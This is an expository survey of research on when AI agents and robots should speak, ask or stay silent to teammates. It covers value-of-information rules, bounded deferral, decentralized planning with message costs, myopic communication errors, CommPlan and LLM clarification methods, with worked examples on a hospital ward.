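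In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to act or to ask when told, for example, to get a pot from "the cabinet". Going from one possible cabinet to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. More serious consequences for a mistake, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added about 4 more. Going from two cabinets to three did not raise the rating for asking, although it raises the chance that a blind guess is wrong from a half to two thirds. People's willingness to act without asking did fall a little further. So people respond to uncertainty and to the seriousness of mistakes, in line with the rule, but perhaps not in proportion. The participants only imagined these situations, and nobody had to answer their questions.

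### Waiting for a better moment

The calculations so far compare asking now with acting now, but the robot can also wait until the nurse has finished counting. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, study a policy they call bounded deferral. The system holds a message until the person is free or until a deadline passes, whichever comes first, and then delivers it. The total expected cost of setting the deadline at time *t* is:

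*W*(*t*) = (*c* + *f*(*t*)) *g*(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ *f*(*s*) (−*g*′(*s*)) d*s*

*g*(*t*) is the probability that the person is still busy at time *t*, *c* is the cost of interrupting them while busy, and *f*(*t*) is the value the message loses if it arrives *t* late. The first part covers the case in which the person is still busy at the deadline, so the team bears both the interruption cost and the loss from the full delay. The integral covers the cases in which the person becomes free earlier, at time *s*, and the team bears only the loss from the delay up to *s*.

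The formula simplifies if the person is equally likely to become free at every moment, at a rate *λ*. Per unit of time, waiting then loses *f*′(*t*), the rate at which the message is losing value, and saves *λc* on average, since the person may become free and spare the team the interruption. The system should keep waiting as long as *f*′(*t*) is less than *λc*.

Suppose the robot can see that the nurse is in deep focus, and that the counting will take another minute on average. A question now costs 4 points and a question afterwards costs 0.5, so waiting can save 3.5 points. A late item loses half a point per minute. The robot can expect the following:

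| What the robot does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Asks at once | 10 − 4 = 6.0 |
| Guesses room A | 7.6 |
| Waits until the nurse is free, then asks | 10 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 9.0 |

If the item isn't urgent, waiting makes a question worthwhile that the robot should otherwise not ask. If each minute of delay lost 5 points, waiting would bring in only 4.5 points and the robot should guess. Urgency makes waiting worse, but it doesn't make the question less disruptive.

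Guessing can't replace a message when only the robot has the news. Suppose the robot notices that the infusion bag in room B will run dry in three minutes, which would lose 20 points. If the robot speaks at once, it loses 3.5 points for interrupting. If it waits for the nurse to finish counting, with no deadline, there is a 5% chance that the nurse is still counting after three minutes, so the expected loss is about 1 point. If it waits but speaks up just before the three minutes end, it has a 5% chance of losing 3.5 points, or 0.17 on average. A deadline helps most when news keeps its value for a while and then loses it quickly. If delay were already harming the patient at a rate of 10 points a minute, more than the 3.5 points a minute that waiting saves, the robot should speak immediately.

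How well deferral works depends on how long people stay busy. Achloptas and Horvitz collected 4,803 busy spells from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes. For the two people who had labelled films of their work, high-cost spells lasted 21 and 202 seconds on average. They estimate that a message arriving during such a spell would wait 11 seconds for the first person and 101 seconds for the second.

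These estimates are half the average spell, which is correct only if all spells are equally long. Messages are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones, so the real wait is longer. For the 113 employees, the average spell and the standard deviation of 52 seconds imply a wait of about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell. Most email can wait that long. The study also counted people as busy according to rules they had set themselves, such as which program was open or whether someone was talking. But a person may close a program and still be holding a number in mind. Experiments on interruption suggest that messages should wait until the recipient finishes a subtask, and such rules detect that moment only roughly.

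Waiting does more harm when an AI agent works alone on a long task, because it may spend the time doing the wrong thing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks, then supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. In one group of tasks, the missing information was the goal. Agents that received the goal after 10% of the work had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, close to the 80% for agents with full instructions from the start. The chance fell to 50% when they received it after 30% of the work and to 39% after 70%, about the same as the 40% for agents that never received it.

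Details about which data to use kept their value for longer. They raised success from 33% to 46% when they came early and to 36% when they came halfway through, but agents that received them near the end did worse than agents that never received them. Gulati and colleagues explain that the value of late information can't exceed its original value times the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on the missing fact. The averages for some types of information rest on very few tasks. The agents also received the facts without asking, so the results measure the harm from delay but not the burden that questions would have put on the user. When an agent's goal is unclear, the value of clarifying it falls fastest at the beginning, so waiting, as one might with a low-priority email, would be a mistake.

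### Running the rule inside a language model

The ward robot has two rooms to consider and a known score for each outcome. An assistant that works with language usually has neither. Dong and colleagues get the missing numbers by prompting a language model for them. In one of their tests, the agent has to guess which of 100 animals the user has in mind. Before each turn it does the following:

- It asks the model how likely each animal is, given the answers so far.
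- It has the model write five yes-or-no questions.
- For each question, it asks the model how the user would reply if the animal were a cat, a whale and so on. Combined with the probabilities, this shows how likely each reply is.
- It adds each possible reply to the conversation in turn, has the model estimate the probabilities again and works out how good its best guess would then be.
- It averages these values, then subtracts the value of guessing now and a fixed cost per question.

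If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it. Otherwise it makes its guess. Considering five questions with two possible replies each takes ten new estimates every turn, so the method uses many more tokens to save the user's attention.

The animal game was half of a test with mixed stakes. In the other half, the agent had to choose among 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points, compared with 1 in the animal game. The scores appear to be the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the cost of the questions. The table shows results with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, at a cost of 0.01 per question.

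| Method | Animals right | Diagnoses right | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Told to ask when unsure | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 6.3 | 10.26 |
| Stops when 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 |
| Value of information | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 |
| Always asks the most allowed | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 |

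The value-of-information agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best agent with a confidence threshold. It did better because it considers how much a mistake would lose, which a confidence threshold ignores. In one diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome, and was wrong. The value-of-information agent kept asking because a mistake would lose 10 points, and after 13 questions it correctly diagnosed constipation. When the task was to identify an animal, it settled on the right answer, alpaca, after eight questions, while the threshold agent needed 17 to reach 90% confidence.

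However, at this low cost per question, an agent that asked as many questions as it could did slightly better than the rule. The rule helps more when the cost is higher. At 0.05 per question, the rule scored 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 6.00 for asking the maximum.

Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even after they tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. That count seems to treat small shortfalls as matches. For example, on an online shopping task with a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the method and 0.54 if it never asked. The clear failures came at high costs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the mixed-stakes test, the method won by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have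 scored 0. A correct calculation would not, on average, do worse than never asking, so the agent must have overestimated the value of its questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply a similar rule in a method called REVOIR, which also considers that the user may correct a wrong answer. If corrections are easy, acting at once can be better than asking, because the user's correction of a first attempt provides the same information. The cost of a message is zero up to a number of words that the user sets, such as 100 words to read or 50 to write, and rises to 1 at twice that number.

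REVOIR was tested on ambiguous questions using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model playing the user. When the first answer was final, REVOIR did best with about 5.6 questions, scoring 0.55 out of 1. A version that tried to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, whether or not this improved the answer, asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, while the uncertainty-reducing version scored 0.58 with 6.9. REVOIR was the only method tested that sent fewer messages when corrections became possible.

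REVOIR was also tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples from other users in its prompt, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

### Where the numbers go wrong

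The rule depends on the cost of a message, which somebody has to choose. Dong and colleagues subtract a fixed 0.01 or 0.05 that did not come from users. They say that measuring a person's mental effort is an open problem and that other cost functions would fit the same rule. In the ward example, raising the cost of interrupting a focused nurse from 4 to 4.5 makes the question cost 2.5 points, enough to keep the robot silent. A flat cost per question also ignores that most people would be more annoyed by the tenth question than the first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask and adds penalties to the agent's score for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking.

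Asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption is better than making up a figure, but people may not know what an interruption does to them. In a study by Altmann and colleagues, interrupted students made far more mistakes on the next step but hardly slowed down. If a nurse doesn't notice that an interruption made them lose count, the price they name will leave out the most serious harm. That harm also falls mainly on the patient, who has no say in the price.

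The agent's beliefs can be wrong too. A set of probabilities is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose the robot is 95% sure the nurse will go to room A, but she goes there only 60% of the time. The robot calculates that asking is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points and keeps quiet, when asking is actually worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. An underconfident robot asks the nurse too often, for answers it hardly needs.

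Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases, where the stakes were higher. They compared only the model's confidence in its top guess with how often that guess was right, but the rule also uses the probabilities of the other candidates and the model's prediction of how its beliefs would change after each reply. Errors in these could explain why Gemini asked too many questions when the cost per question was high. GPT-4.1 also barely responded to cost, averaging 11.8 questions per animal at a cost of 0.01 and 11.5 at 0.05.

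Finally, both methods are myopic: they judge each message as if there were no later chance to communicate. Suppose the nurse might need any of four items, all equally likely, and the robot can ask only yes-or-no questions that cost 2 points each. A guess is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 points. One question cuts the four items to two and raises this to 7, a gain of 1.5, so a myopic robot doesn't ask. But two questions identify the item, which is worth 10, a gain of 4.5 for a cost of 4, so the robot should ask both. An agent that plans whole sequences of messages avoids this mistake but must consider many more possibilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept the one-step estimate because it keeps the calculation manageable, and they name longer lookahead as the next step.

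## Planning when to speak over the course of a shared task

A robot that weighs one question at a time also ignores what its teammate may say a minute later. To account for later messages, a team needs a plan for the whole task that covers what each member does, and whether they speak, in every situation that might come up. Computer scientists stated this problem precisely in the early 2000s and proved that solving it exactly takes too much computation for all but very small tasks. Much of the later work has focused on approximate rules that a machine can run.

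### A team with one reward and several points of view

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first appeared in 2004) each present a model of such a team. The two models are equivalent if the agents remember everything they have seen and heard.

Goldman and Zilberstein's model is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process with communication. "Decentralized" means each agent chooses its own actions. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agents' current actions. In their running example, two robots on a grid have to meet as soon as possible but cannot see each other.

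| Part of the model | In the example |
|---|---|
| States | Where the two robots are |
| Actions for each agent | Moving one square |
| Transition probabilities | A robot that tries to move may stay where it is |
| Observations and their probabilities | Each robot observes its own position |
| One reward for the whole team | A small loss for every step until they meet |
| Time limit | The number of steps they have |
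| Messages, including an empty one | "I am at column 3, row 5", or nothing |
| A cost for each message | The empty message costs nothing |

At each step the robots act, observe the result and then choose what to send, and the messages arrive at once. A policy for one robot therefore has two halves. One half turns everything the robot has seen and heard so far into an action, and the other turns it into a message. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total:

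*V* = E[ Σ (*R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) − *C*(*σ*₁) − *C*(*σ*₂)) ]

The sum runs over all the steps of the task. *R* is the team's reward when the agents take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in state *s*, and *C*(*σ*) is the cost of message *σ*. If the team loses 1 point for each step before the robots meet and a message costs 3 points, a robot should report its position only if doing so makes them meet more than three steps sooner on average.

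Both models leave out several costs of communication that people face. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every agent receives every message instantly and correctly. They note that their model could represent delay, noise or the mental effort of listening in the step where an agent updates its beliefs after a message. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that the agents can discuss their plans at no cost before they start, so only messages sent during the task have a cost.

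### What a price on messages does to the problem

Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages are free, agents that report everything they observe can do at least as well as agents following any other policy. From the reports, they can work out what each of them would have said under a policy that has them speak less, and then act as if they had heard only that.

Once every agent has every observation, the team faces the same problem as a single planner who receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. Such a planner can summarize all past observations and actions as a probability for each possible state of the world.

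Without messages, no such summary exists, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the length of the task. For example, two agents might each choose among three actions at each step and then observe one of two signals. Each agent's plan must give an action for every sequence of signals the agent might have received. In a task of three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such sequences, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 plans per agent and about 4.8 million pairs of plans. A fourth step raises this to about 206 trillion pairs. The agents' plans also can't be chosen separately, because an agent's best action depends on how its teammate will respond to signals that only the teammate has seen.

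Pynadath and Tambe classified the problem by what the agents can see and what messages cost. The table gives each case's complexity class, which measures how fast the computation grows with the size of the problem.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Their pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
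| Even pooled observations leave doubt | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| No agent observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

For problems in P, computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the hardest problems in NEXP, it grows at least exponentially, and these problems have been proven to lie outside P. NP and PSPACE lie in between. Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, because the agents there either see everything or have nothing to report.

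Planning a shared task in which messages have a cost is as hard as planning one in which messages are banned, because the cost can be so high that nobody would ever speak. A method that solved every problem with costly messages would therefore also solve every problem without messages.

Even so, a small charge for messages doesn't ruin an easy task. Let *V* be what the team would earn if messages were free. When messages cost points, the team can earn at most *V*, and if the agents report everything, they earn *V* minus the total charge for the reports. Two robots that each report at every one of 50 steps, at 0.01 points per message, are therefore within 1 point of the best possible result. At 0.5 points per message, they could fall 50 points short. The choice of when to speak matters most when the charge is too large to ignore but not so large that silence is obviously right.

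Goldman and Zilberstein also found a class of tasks in which planning with messages that carry a cost is easier. Suppose two rovers work far apart, so that neither affects what the other sees or where it can go, and their positions together make up the whole state. The problem is then only NP-complete. Each rover needs to remember just its own latest position, the time, and what the two knew when they last exchanged messages. If all messages cost the same, the best one is the rover's latest observation, but if shorter messages cost less, sending a single coordinate may be better.

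### Speaking when it would change the plan

In the 1990s Tambe built STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents, which uses a much simpler rule. When an agent sees that the team has reached its goal, it tells the others only if

*τ* × *C*ₘ > *C*꜀

where *τ* is the probability that some of the others haven't noticed, *C*ₘ is what the team loses if they carry on needlessly, and *C*꜀ is the cost of the message. With a 30% chance of a 10-point loss, the agent speaks if the message costs less than 3 points. An alternative from the same period had agents announce success every time, whatever the message cost.

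When Pynadath and Tambe ran STEAM's rule inside their model, it led agents to communicate too much in a wide range of tasks. One reason may be that the designer sets *τ* and *C*ₘ once for each goal, so an agent uses the same numbers regardless of what it has seen. Pynadath and Tambe derived a better test, which compares the team's expected reward with and without the announcement over every way the task might continue. Agents that used this test earned more reward but needed far more computation.

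*Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) moved much of the planning from before the task to during it. Before the task, a computer solves an easier version of the problem, in which agents can send messages without penalty. During the task, each agent keeps a list of everything the team might have observed, with a probability for each possibility, and uses it to choose the team's next action. The agents always choose the same action because they calculate from the same information. An agent adds its private observations to this information only by sending them, and it sends them only if they would improve the team's choice of action.

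A standard test of such methods puts a tiger behind one of two doors. Two agents can each listen or open a door, and in the usual version each hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. They do best when they open the safe door together.

Suppose, for example, that the plan is to listen until the team is at least 95% sure. If one agent hears a growl on the left, reporting it would raise the team's belief in "left" from 50% to 85%. The team would keep listening either way, so the agent says nothing. If it hears a second growl on the left, its two observations together would raise the belief to 97%. Reporting them would now lead both agents to open the right-hand door, so the agent sends both, provided the gain exceeds the cost of the message. If the other agent has meanwhile heard two growls on the right, it will send those, the evidence will cancel out, and the team will keep listening.

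In a doctoral thesis, Roth (2007) reports that a team using this approach in the tiger task sent 82.3% fewer messages than agents that shared everything at every step, and earned 74.4% as much reward. The team still shared about half of its observations, because one message could contain several. It earned less because it was more cautious, as agents that hold back evidence tend to listen for longer.

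Whether this was a good trade depends on how much of the reward each message uses up, which the comparison leaves out. If every message uses up the same amount, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the team that sent fewer messages does better only if full communication would use up more than about 31% of the reward.

Agents can communicate less without lowering their reward. In a task where two agents had to meet at a goal and signal at the same time, Roth had each agent plan for itself and ask its teammate for information only when the answer might change its own next move. The agents exchanged 43.8% less information than a team that shared everything, with no loss of reward. This worked because for much of the task neither agent's best move depended on where the other was.

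A team can also schedule its exchanges in advance. In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011), agents work separately on simpler tasks between exchanges, and an algorithm computes the best times for them to share what they have learned.

### Myopic rules when the teammate can also speak

Roth's test is myopic, since it asks only whether a message is worth sending now. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, examined where this assumption goes wrong in a team. In their model, a message from either agent makes both report their situation, for a single cost *C*. The basic myopic rule is to speak if the following sum is positive:

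VoC = Σ *P*(*s*ⱼ) [*V*\*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) − *C* − *V*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)]

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's own situation, and *P*(*s*ⱼ) is the probability that its teammate is in situation *s*ⱼ. *V* is the team's expected value if both carry on with their present plans, and *V*\* is its expected value if they report and make new plans. Both are calculated as if nobody will speak again.

Becker and colleagues illustrate one error with an example of two rovers that collect rocks. The first rover is equally likely to find a rock of type A or type B. The second can go to a site with type A or one with type B, and the team earns 10 extra points if the two rocks match. The second rover plans to collect type A, so the team will earn 12 points if the first rover finds A and 2 if it finds B.

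If the first rover has found B, it knows that a message would gain 10 points, so it speaks if *C* is below 10. The second rover doesn't know what the first has found, so it calculates a gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 points from asking and asks whenever *C* is below 5. Asking is always a waste, because the first rover would already have spoken if it had found B. The table shows the team's expected points.

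| Cost of a message | Both rovers follow the myopic rule | Only the first rover speaks, if it finds B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under the myopic rule, the team does better when the penalty for a message is 5 points than when it is 4, because the larger penalty stops the second rover from asking.

In larger problems, two agents that each follow the rule can do worse than if neither ever spoke. This happens when both count the same benefit. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, one agent sees a gain of 2 points from speaking in a certain situation, and the other sees a gain of 1 point from speaking in another. Both figures include the same 4 points for the case where the two situations occur together. The team can collect those points only once, so if both agents speak, the total gain is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. If only the agent with the larger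 gain speaks, the team gains 2 points. Agents can avoid this error by jointly choosing their rules for speaking.

### Silence as a message

Becker and colleagues illustrate the rovers' mistake with the example of a couple cooking dinner. Alice goes to the shop for ingredients while Bob starts on the rest of the meal. If Bob followed the myopic rule, he would keep phoning to find out whether the car had broken down or the shop had run out. He doesn't need to, because Alice would call if something went wrong.

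How much Bob can learn from silence depends on how reliably Alice would have called if there were a problem. Suppose the chance of a problem is 10%, and Alice has not called by the time she would have found out about one.

| Chance that Alice calls if there is a problem | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the second row, for example, the probability of a problem and no call is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of silence is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the probability of a problem given silence is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%.

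The same reasoning applies on the ward. If the robot always reports an empty cupboard, the nurse can take its silence to mean that the infusion bags are there, without either of them spending time on a message. This works only if the robot has looked in the cupboard, the nurse is within earshot, and the nurse has learned that the robot makes such reports. The robot's communication policy therefore has to be part of their common ground.

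A teammate may also be silent because their phone or radio has failed. Suppose that Alice would always call about a problem, but her phone fails one time in ten. Bob's situation then matches the third row of the table, not the fourth, and there is a 1.1% chance of an unnoticed disaster. Teams that find this risk too high have a reason to send regular "all is well" messages, even though these convey almost nothing when the channel works. Navy crews' habit of answering "roger" serves a similar purpose.

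Agents can also pass on information without a message by acting where others can see them. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots that agree in advance to meet at one place if the first sees the second at a certain spot, and at another place otherwise. They could also base the choice on whether the sun is shining, since both can see that. Either agreement lets them settle on a meeting place later without sending a message.

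### Waiting for a later chance

The myopic rule's other error concerns the speaker's own future. If speaking now is worth anything at all, the agent speaks, even if waiting one step would be better. Becker and colleagues have the agent also estimate the value of possibly speaking one step later:

VoC-delay = Σ *P*(*s*ᵢ′) × max(0, VoC(*s*ᵢ′))

The sum runs over the situations *s*ᵢ′ that the agent might be in at the next step. The maximum with zero is there because the agent can stay silent if the news turns out to be unimportant. The agent speaks now only if doing so is worth more than waiting, and it makes the comparison again at the next step.

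They illustrate this with two rovers that may each discover something that matters to the other, one of them a step earlier. At certain message costs, rovers that followed the myopic rule exchanged an average of one message, while rovers that considered waiting exchanged half a message and collected the same reward, because one late exchange could cover both discoveries. The myopic assumption made the robot ask too little in the earlier example of the nurse and four items, but here it makes agents speak too soon and too often.

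Becker and colleagues combined both corrections in an algorithm that looks a chosen number of steps ahead. They tested it on simulated Mars rovers with limited batteries, and on two satellites that earned a bonus for photographing the same place at the same moment. Under the myopic rule, the first satellite communicated too often after its first scan, when it should have waited to see how long the second satellite's scan took. The new algorithm almost always did better, except when messages were free or never useful. Computing the myopic rule for the rover task took about 11 seconds, and correcting only for the teammate's messages took about 50% longer.

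Even this algorithm doesn't guarantee the best result, because the agents still choose their physical actions as if nobody would speak again. Two satellites might therefore avoid a plan that works well only if they can call each other halfway through. An agent has to choose actions and messages together to find such plans.

### Questioning an unfamiliar teammate

The methods described so far assume that the agents know one another's plans, at least at the start, but the robot on the ward doesn't know which plan the nurse is following. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone consider a robot that has a list of plans its teammate might be following and can either watch or ask a question at a cost. They compare two plans by the expected divergence point, the average number of steps before the plans would lead the teammate to do different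 things.

For example, suppose the nurse might be heading for any of four rooms. Rooms A and B are at the left end of a corridor, and C and D are at the right end. The nurse will turn left or right after two steps, but the robot can't tell A from B, or C from D, by watching until step 12. If the robot asks "Left or right?", it learns only what it would have seen two steps later. It does better to ask "Is it either A or C?", because the answer and the nurse's turn together identify the room.

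Whether the robot should ask depends on when it must choose an item from the cupboard. If it doesn't have to choose until step 15, it can watch where the nurse goes at step 12 instead of asking, but if it must choose at step 5, it can't wait that long. Even when it needs to ask, it should not necessarily do so at once, because the nurse may reveal the room by stopping for a colleague or taking another route.

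A familiar human teammate, unlike a program, is also free to ignore what the robot says. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave their table-carrying robot separate estimates of how willing its partner was to follow its spoken commands and its movements. In their online experiment, every participant switched to the robot's better way of turning the table when the robot could give commands, compared with 60% when it could only move. Trust in the robot was comparable in the two groups. Giving a reason instead of a command worked less well, because many participants doubted that the robot was telling the truth.

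### CommPlan and the cooperative kitchen

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) extended this approach to several kinds of message. Its planner, CommPlan, controls a robot arm that prepares four meals with a person. The person collects ingredients from a pantry, makes a sandwich at one of two stations and wraps it at one of two others. The robot pours juice into a cup at each of the four stations. The two can't work at the same station at the same time, so each may have to wait for the other.

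The robot and the person can see everything in the kitchen except each other's intentions, so the robot doesn't know which station the person is heading for. CommPlan treats the person as part of the environment, with habits that a model can predict. It therefore only has to plan for the robot, which avoids the worst of the complexity results. The robot can send three kinds of message.

- It can inform the person of its own next step, as in "I am going to pour juice at station 2". CommPlan assumes that the person will then probably avoid that station, and it penalises the robot for breaking its word.
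- It can ask "Where are you going?". CommPlan assumes that the person answers 90% of the time and that the robot receives the right answer in 90% of those cases, so a question yields the truth about 81% of the time.
- It can give a command, such as "Please make the next sandwich at station 1". This can work only while the person is at the pantry, since only then do they have ingredients in hand and a station to choose.

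To model the person, the researchers first recorded three people preparing meals without communicating and used the recordings to estimate how people choose their next station. They then specified by hand how each message would change that choice, because collecting enough conversations to learn from would have been hard, and a robot that communicated badly during training might have lost people's trust.

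They also set the cost of messages by hand. In their formula, the cost *t* seconds after the robot last spoke is

cost(*t*) = *ρ*ₐ × *ρ*_b^(1 − *t*/*h*)

until *h* seconds have passed, and *ρ*ₐ after that. With their settings of *ρ*ₐ = 1, *ρ*_b = 15 and *h* = 3 seconds, another message costs 15 points immediately after the last one, about 3.9 points after a second and a half, and 1 point from three seconds onwards. A cost of this shape discourages the robot from speaking in bursts. It also gives the robot a reason to plan ahead, because a trivial remark now makes an important one more expensive a second later.

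CommPlan weighs actions and messages together. Every 0.3 seconds, it simulates how the task might continue and chooses one of 13 options, such as moving towards a cup, waiting or speaking. In one recorded session, the robot first asked the person to make the next sandwich at station 2, because it predicted that their paths would otherwise cross. It did not repeat the request after the person went there.

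Fifteen people prepared meals with three versions of the robot. One never spoke, one followed rules that the researchers wrote by hand, and one used CommPlan. The handwritten rules told the robot to ask when no destination was at least 35% likely, announce each new activity, give a command if the person was at the pantry and the two were about to get in each other's way, and stay silent for three seconds after each message. The team lost points for every moment the task took and for collisions, so scores closer to zero are better. The table gives the averages.

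| Robot | Reward | Time taken | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned a significantly better reward than the silent robot (p < 0.05) and the robot with hand-written rules (p < 0.01). The researchers report no test between the other two, so it is unclear whether the hand-written rules were worse than silence. The differences in time were not significant (p = 0.11), and neither were the differences in participants' ratings of the three robots.

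The robot with CommPlan spoke more than the one with rules, and its team still did better, so the team with the rule-based robot can't have done worse because its robot talked too much. The rewards in the table don't appear to include the cost of the messages, but subtracting it would probably not change the order. CommPlan led the silent robot by 55.8 points and sent 5.4 messages, so each message would have to cost more than about 10 points to erase the lead. A message sent at least three seconds after the last one cost 1 point.

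It is less clear why CommPlan did better. The robot with hand-written rules used the same planner for its movements, but that planner did not account for the robot's own messages. The robot might announce "I am going to station 3" and then move as though the person had heard nothing, whereas CommPlan could plan on the person keeping away from station 3. CommPlan's advantage may therefore have come as much from planning its movements around its messages as from choosing better moments to speak. A comparison with a robot that followed the same hand-written rules for speaking but also planned its movements around its messages would help to separate the two.

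CommPlan was also designed to maximise the reward, and the researchers chose the collision penalty and other weights. They did not measure what a message cost the participants. Unhelkar and colleagues call modelling these costs important but under-explored, and they found the cost settings harder to choose as they gave the robot more things to say. CommPlan also sometimes repeated itself, once telling a person twice that it was going to the same cup. Participants commented that they would have liked more back-and-forth conversation.

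### Planners since CommPlan

CommPlan assumes that both partners can see whether a plan is still possible. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023) covers cases in which only one partner has noticed that the usual routine no longer works. For example, a delivery robot may have found the lift out of order while the nurse still expects the robot to use it. The robot tracks which plans each partner believes are possible and what each believes about the other's beliefs. It simulates possible continuations to decide whether to adapt silently, explain that a plan has become impossible, announce what it will do or ask a question.

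Another approach reduces how much agents have to share. Instead of sending all its observations, an agent can suggest an action and leave its teammate to infer the reasons. In the tiger task, an agent that suggests opening the right-hand door has presumably heard the tiger on the left several times. An earlier method treated such suggestions as evidence, but assumed that the agent making them knew the true state of the world. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) deals with the more realistic case in which a suggestion reflects only what the agent believes. An agent that has misheard the tiger twice may suggest the wrong door, and its teammate can't tell this from the suggestion alone.

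Like CommPlan, the 2025 system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* penalizes a question more if it comes soon after the last one, but its robot asks about goals that nobody listed beforehand.

Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues run one-step rules inside language models. These rules can lead to the second rover's mistake, because an assistant may ask for something the user was about to mention anyway. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, is less prone to this because it allows for corrections from the user, so it can leave some of the talking to its partner, as Bob does.

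## Choosing what to say by modelling the listener

A message that is too short shifts work onto the listener. To judge how much it can leave out, the speaker needs a listener model, an estimate of what the listener believes, wants and is attending to. For example, if the robot at the cupboard knows that the nurse has just come out of room B, it may be able to say "the infusion" without saying whose.

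### Sharing the work of a description

The principle of least collaborative effort comes from an experiment that Clark ran before his work with Brennan. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from tangrams, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could arrange their own set the same way. Eight pairs did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

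On the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place. They could use shorter descriptions because they had agreed on how to see each figure, and that agreement was now part of their common ground.

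The students often offered a phrase they suspected was not enough and let their partner accept, question or replace it. Older theories of least effort had predicted that speakers would use the shortest phrase that picks out the right thing. In one exchange, the director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left. The matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left, and the director agreed and used the matcher's phrase on the next round.

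Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that speakers may not perfect their first phrase because they lack time to plan it, because it would be too complicated to follow in one go, or because they don't know enough about the listener to find it. Suppose a complete description takes 8 seconds and always works. A short one takes 3 seconds, and if it fails the pair needs another 10 seconds to sort out the confusion. The short description saves time on average if it works in more than half of cases. This assumes the listener notices the confusion, but a nurse who confidently misunderstands a short message about a drug dose won't ask for clarification.

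*Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Davies, 2006) questions whether people minimise the total work. It studied recorded conversations in which one person described a route on a map for another to draw. The two maps didn't have all the same landmarks, so a careful speaker would ask "Do you have a burnt cottage?" before using it as a landmark, while a speaker who took a risk would just say to go left past it. Speakers tried to save their own effort, sometimes at the expense of the task. With practice, people made fewer mistakes, but their conversations did not get shorter. Pairs in which both people made a similar amount of effort did better, but pairs that made more effort in total did not.

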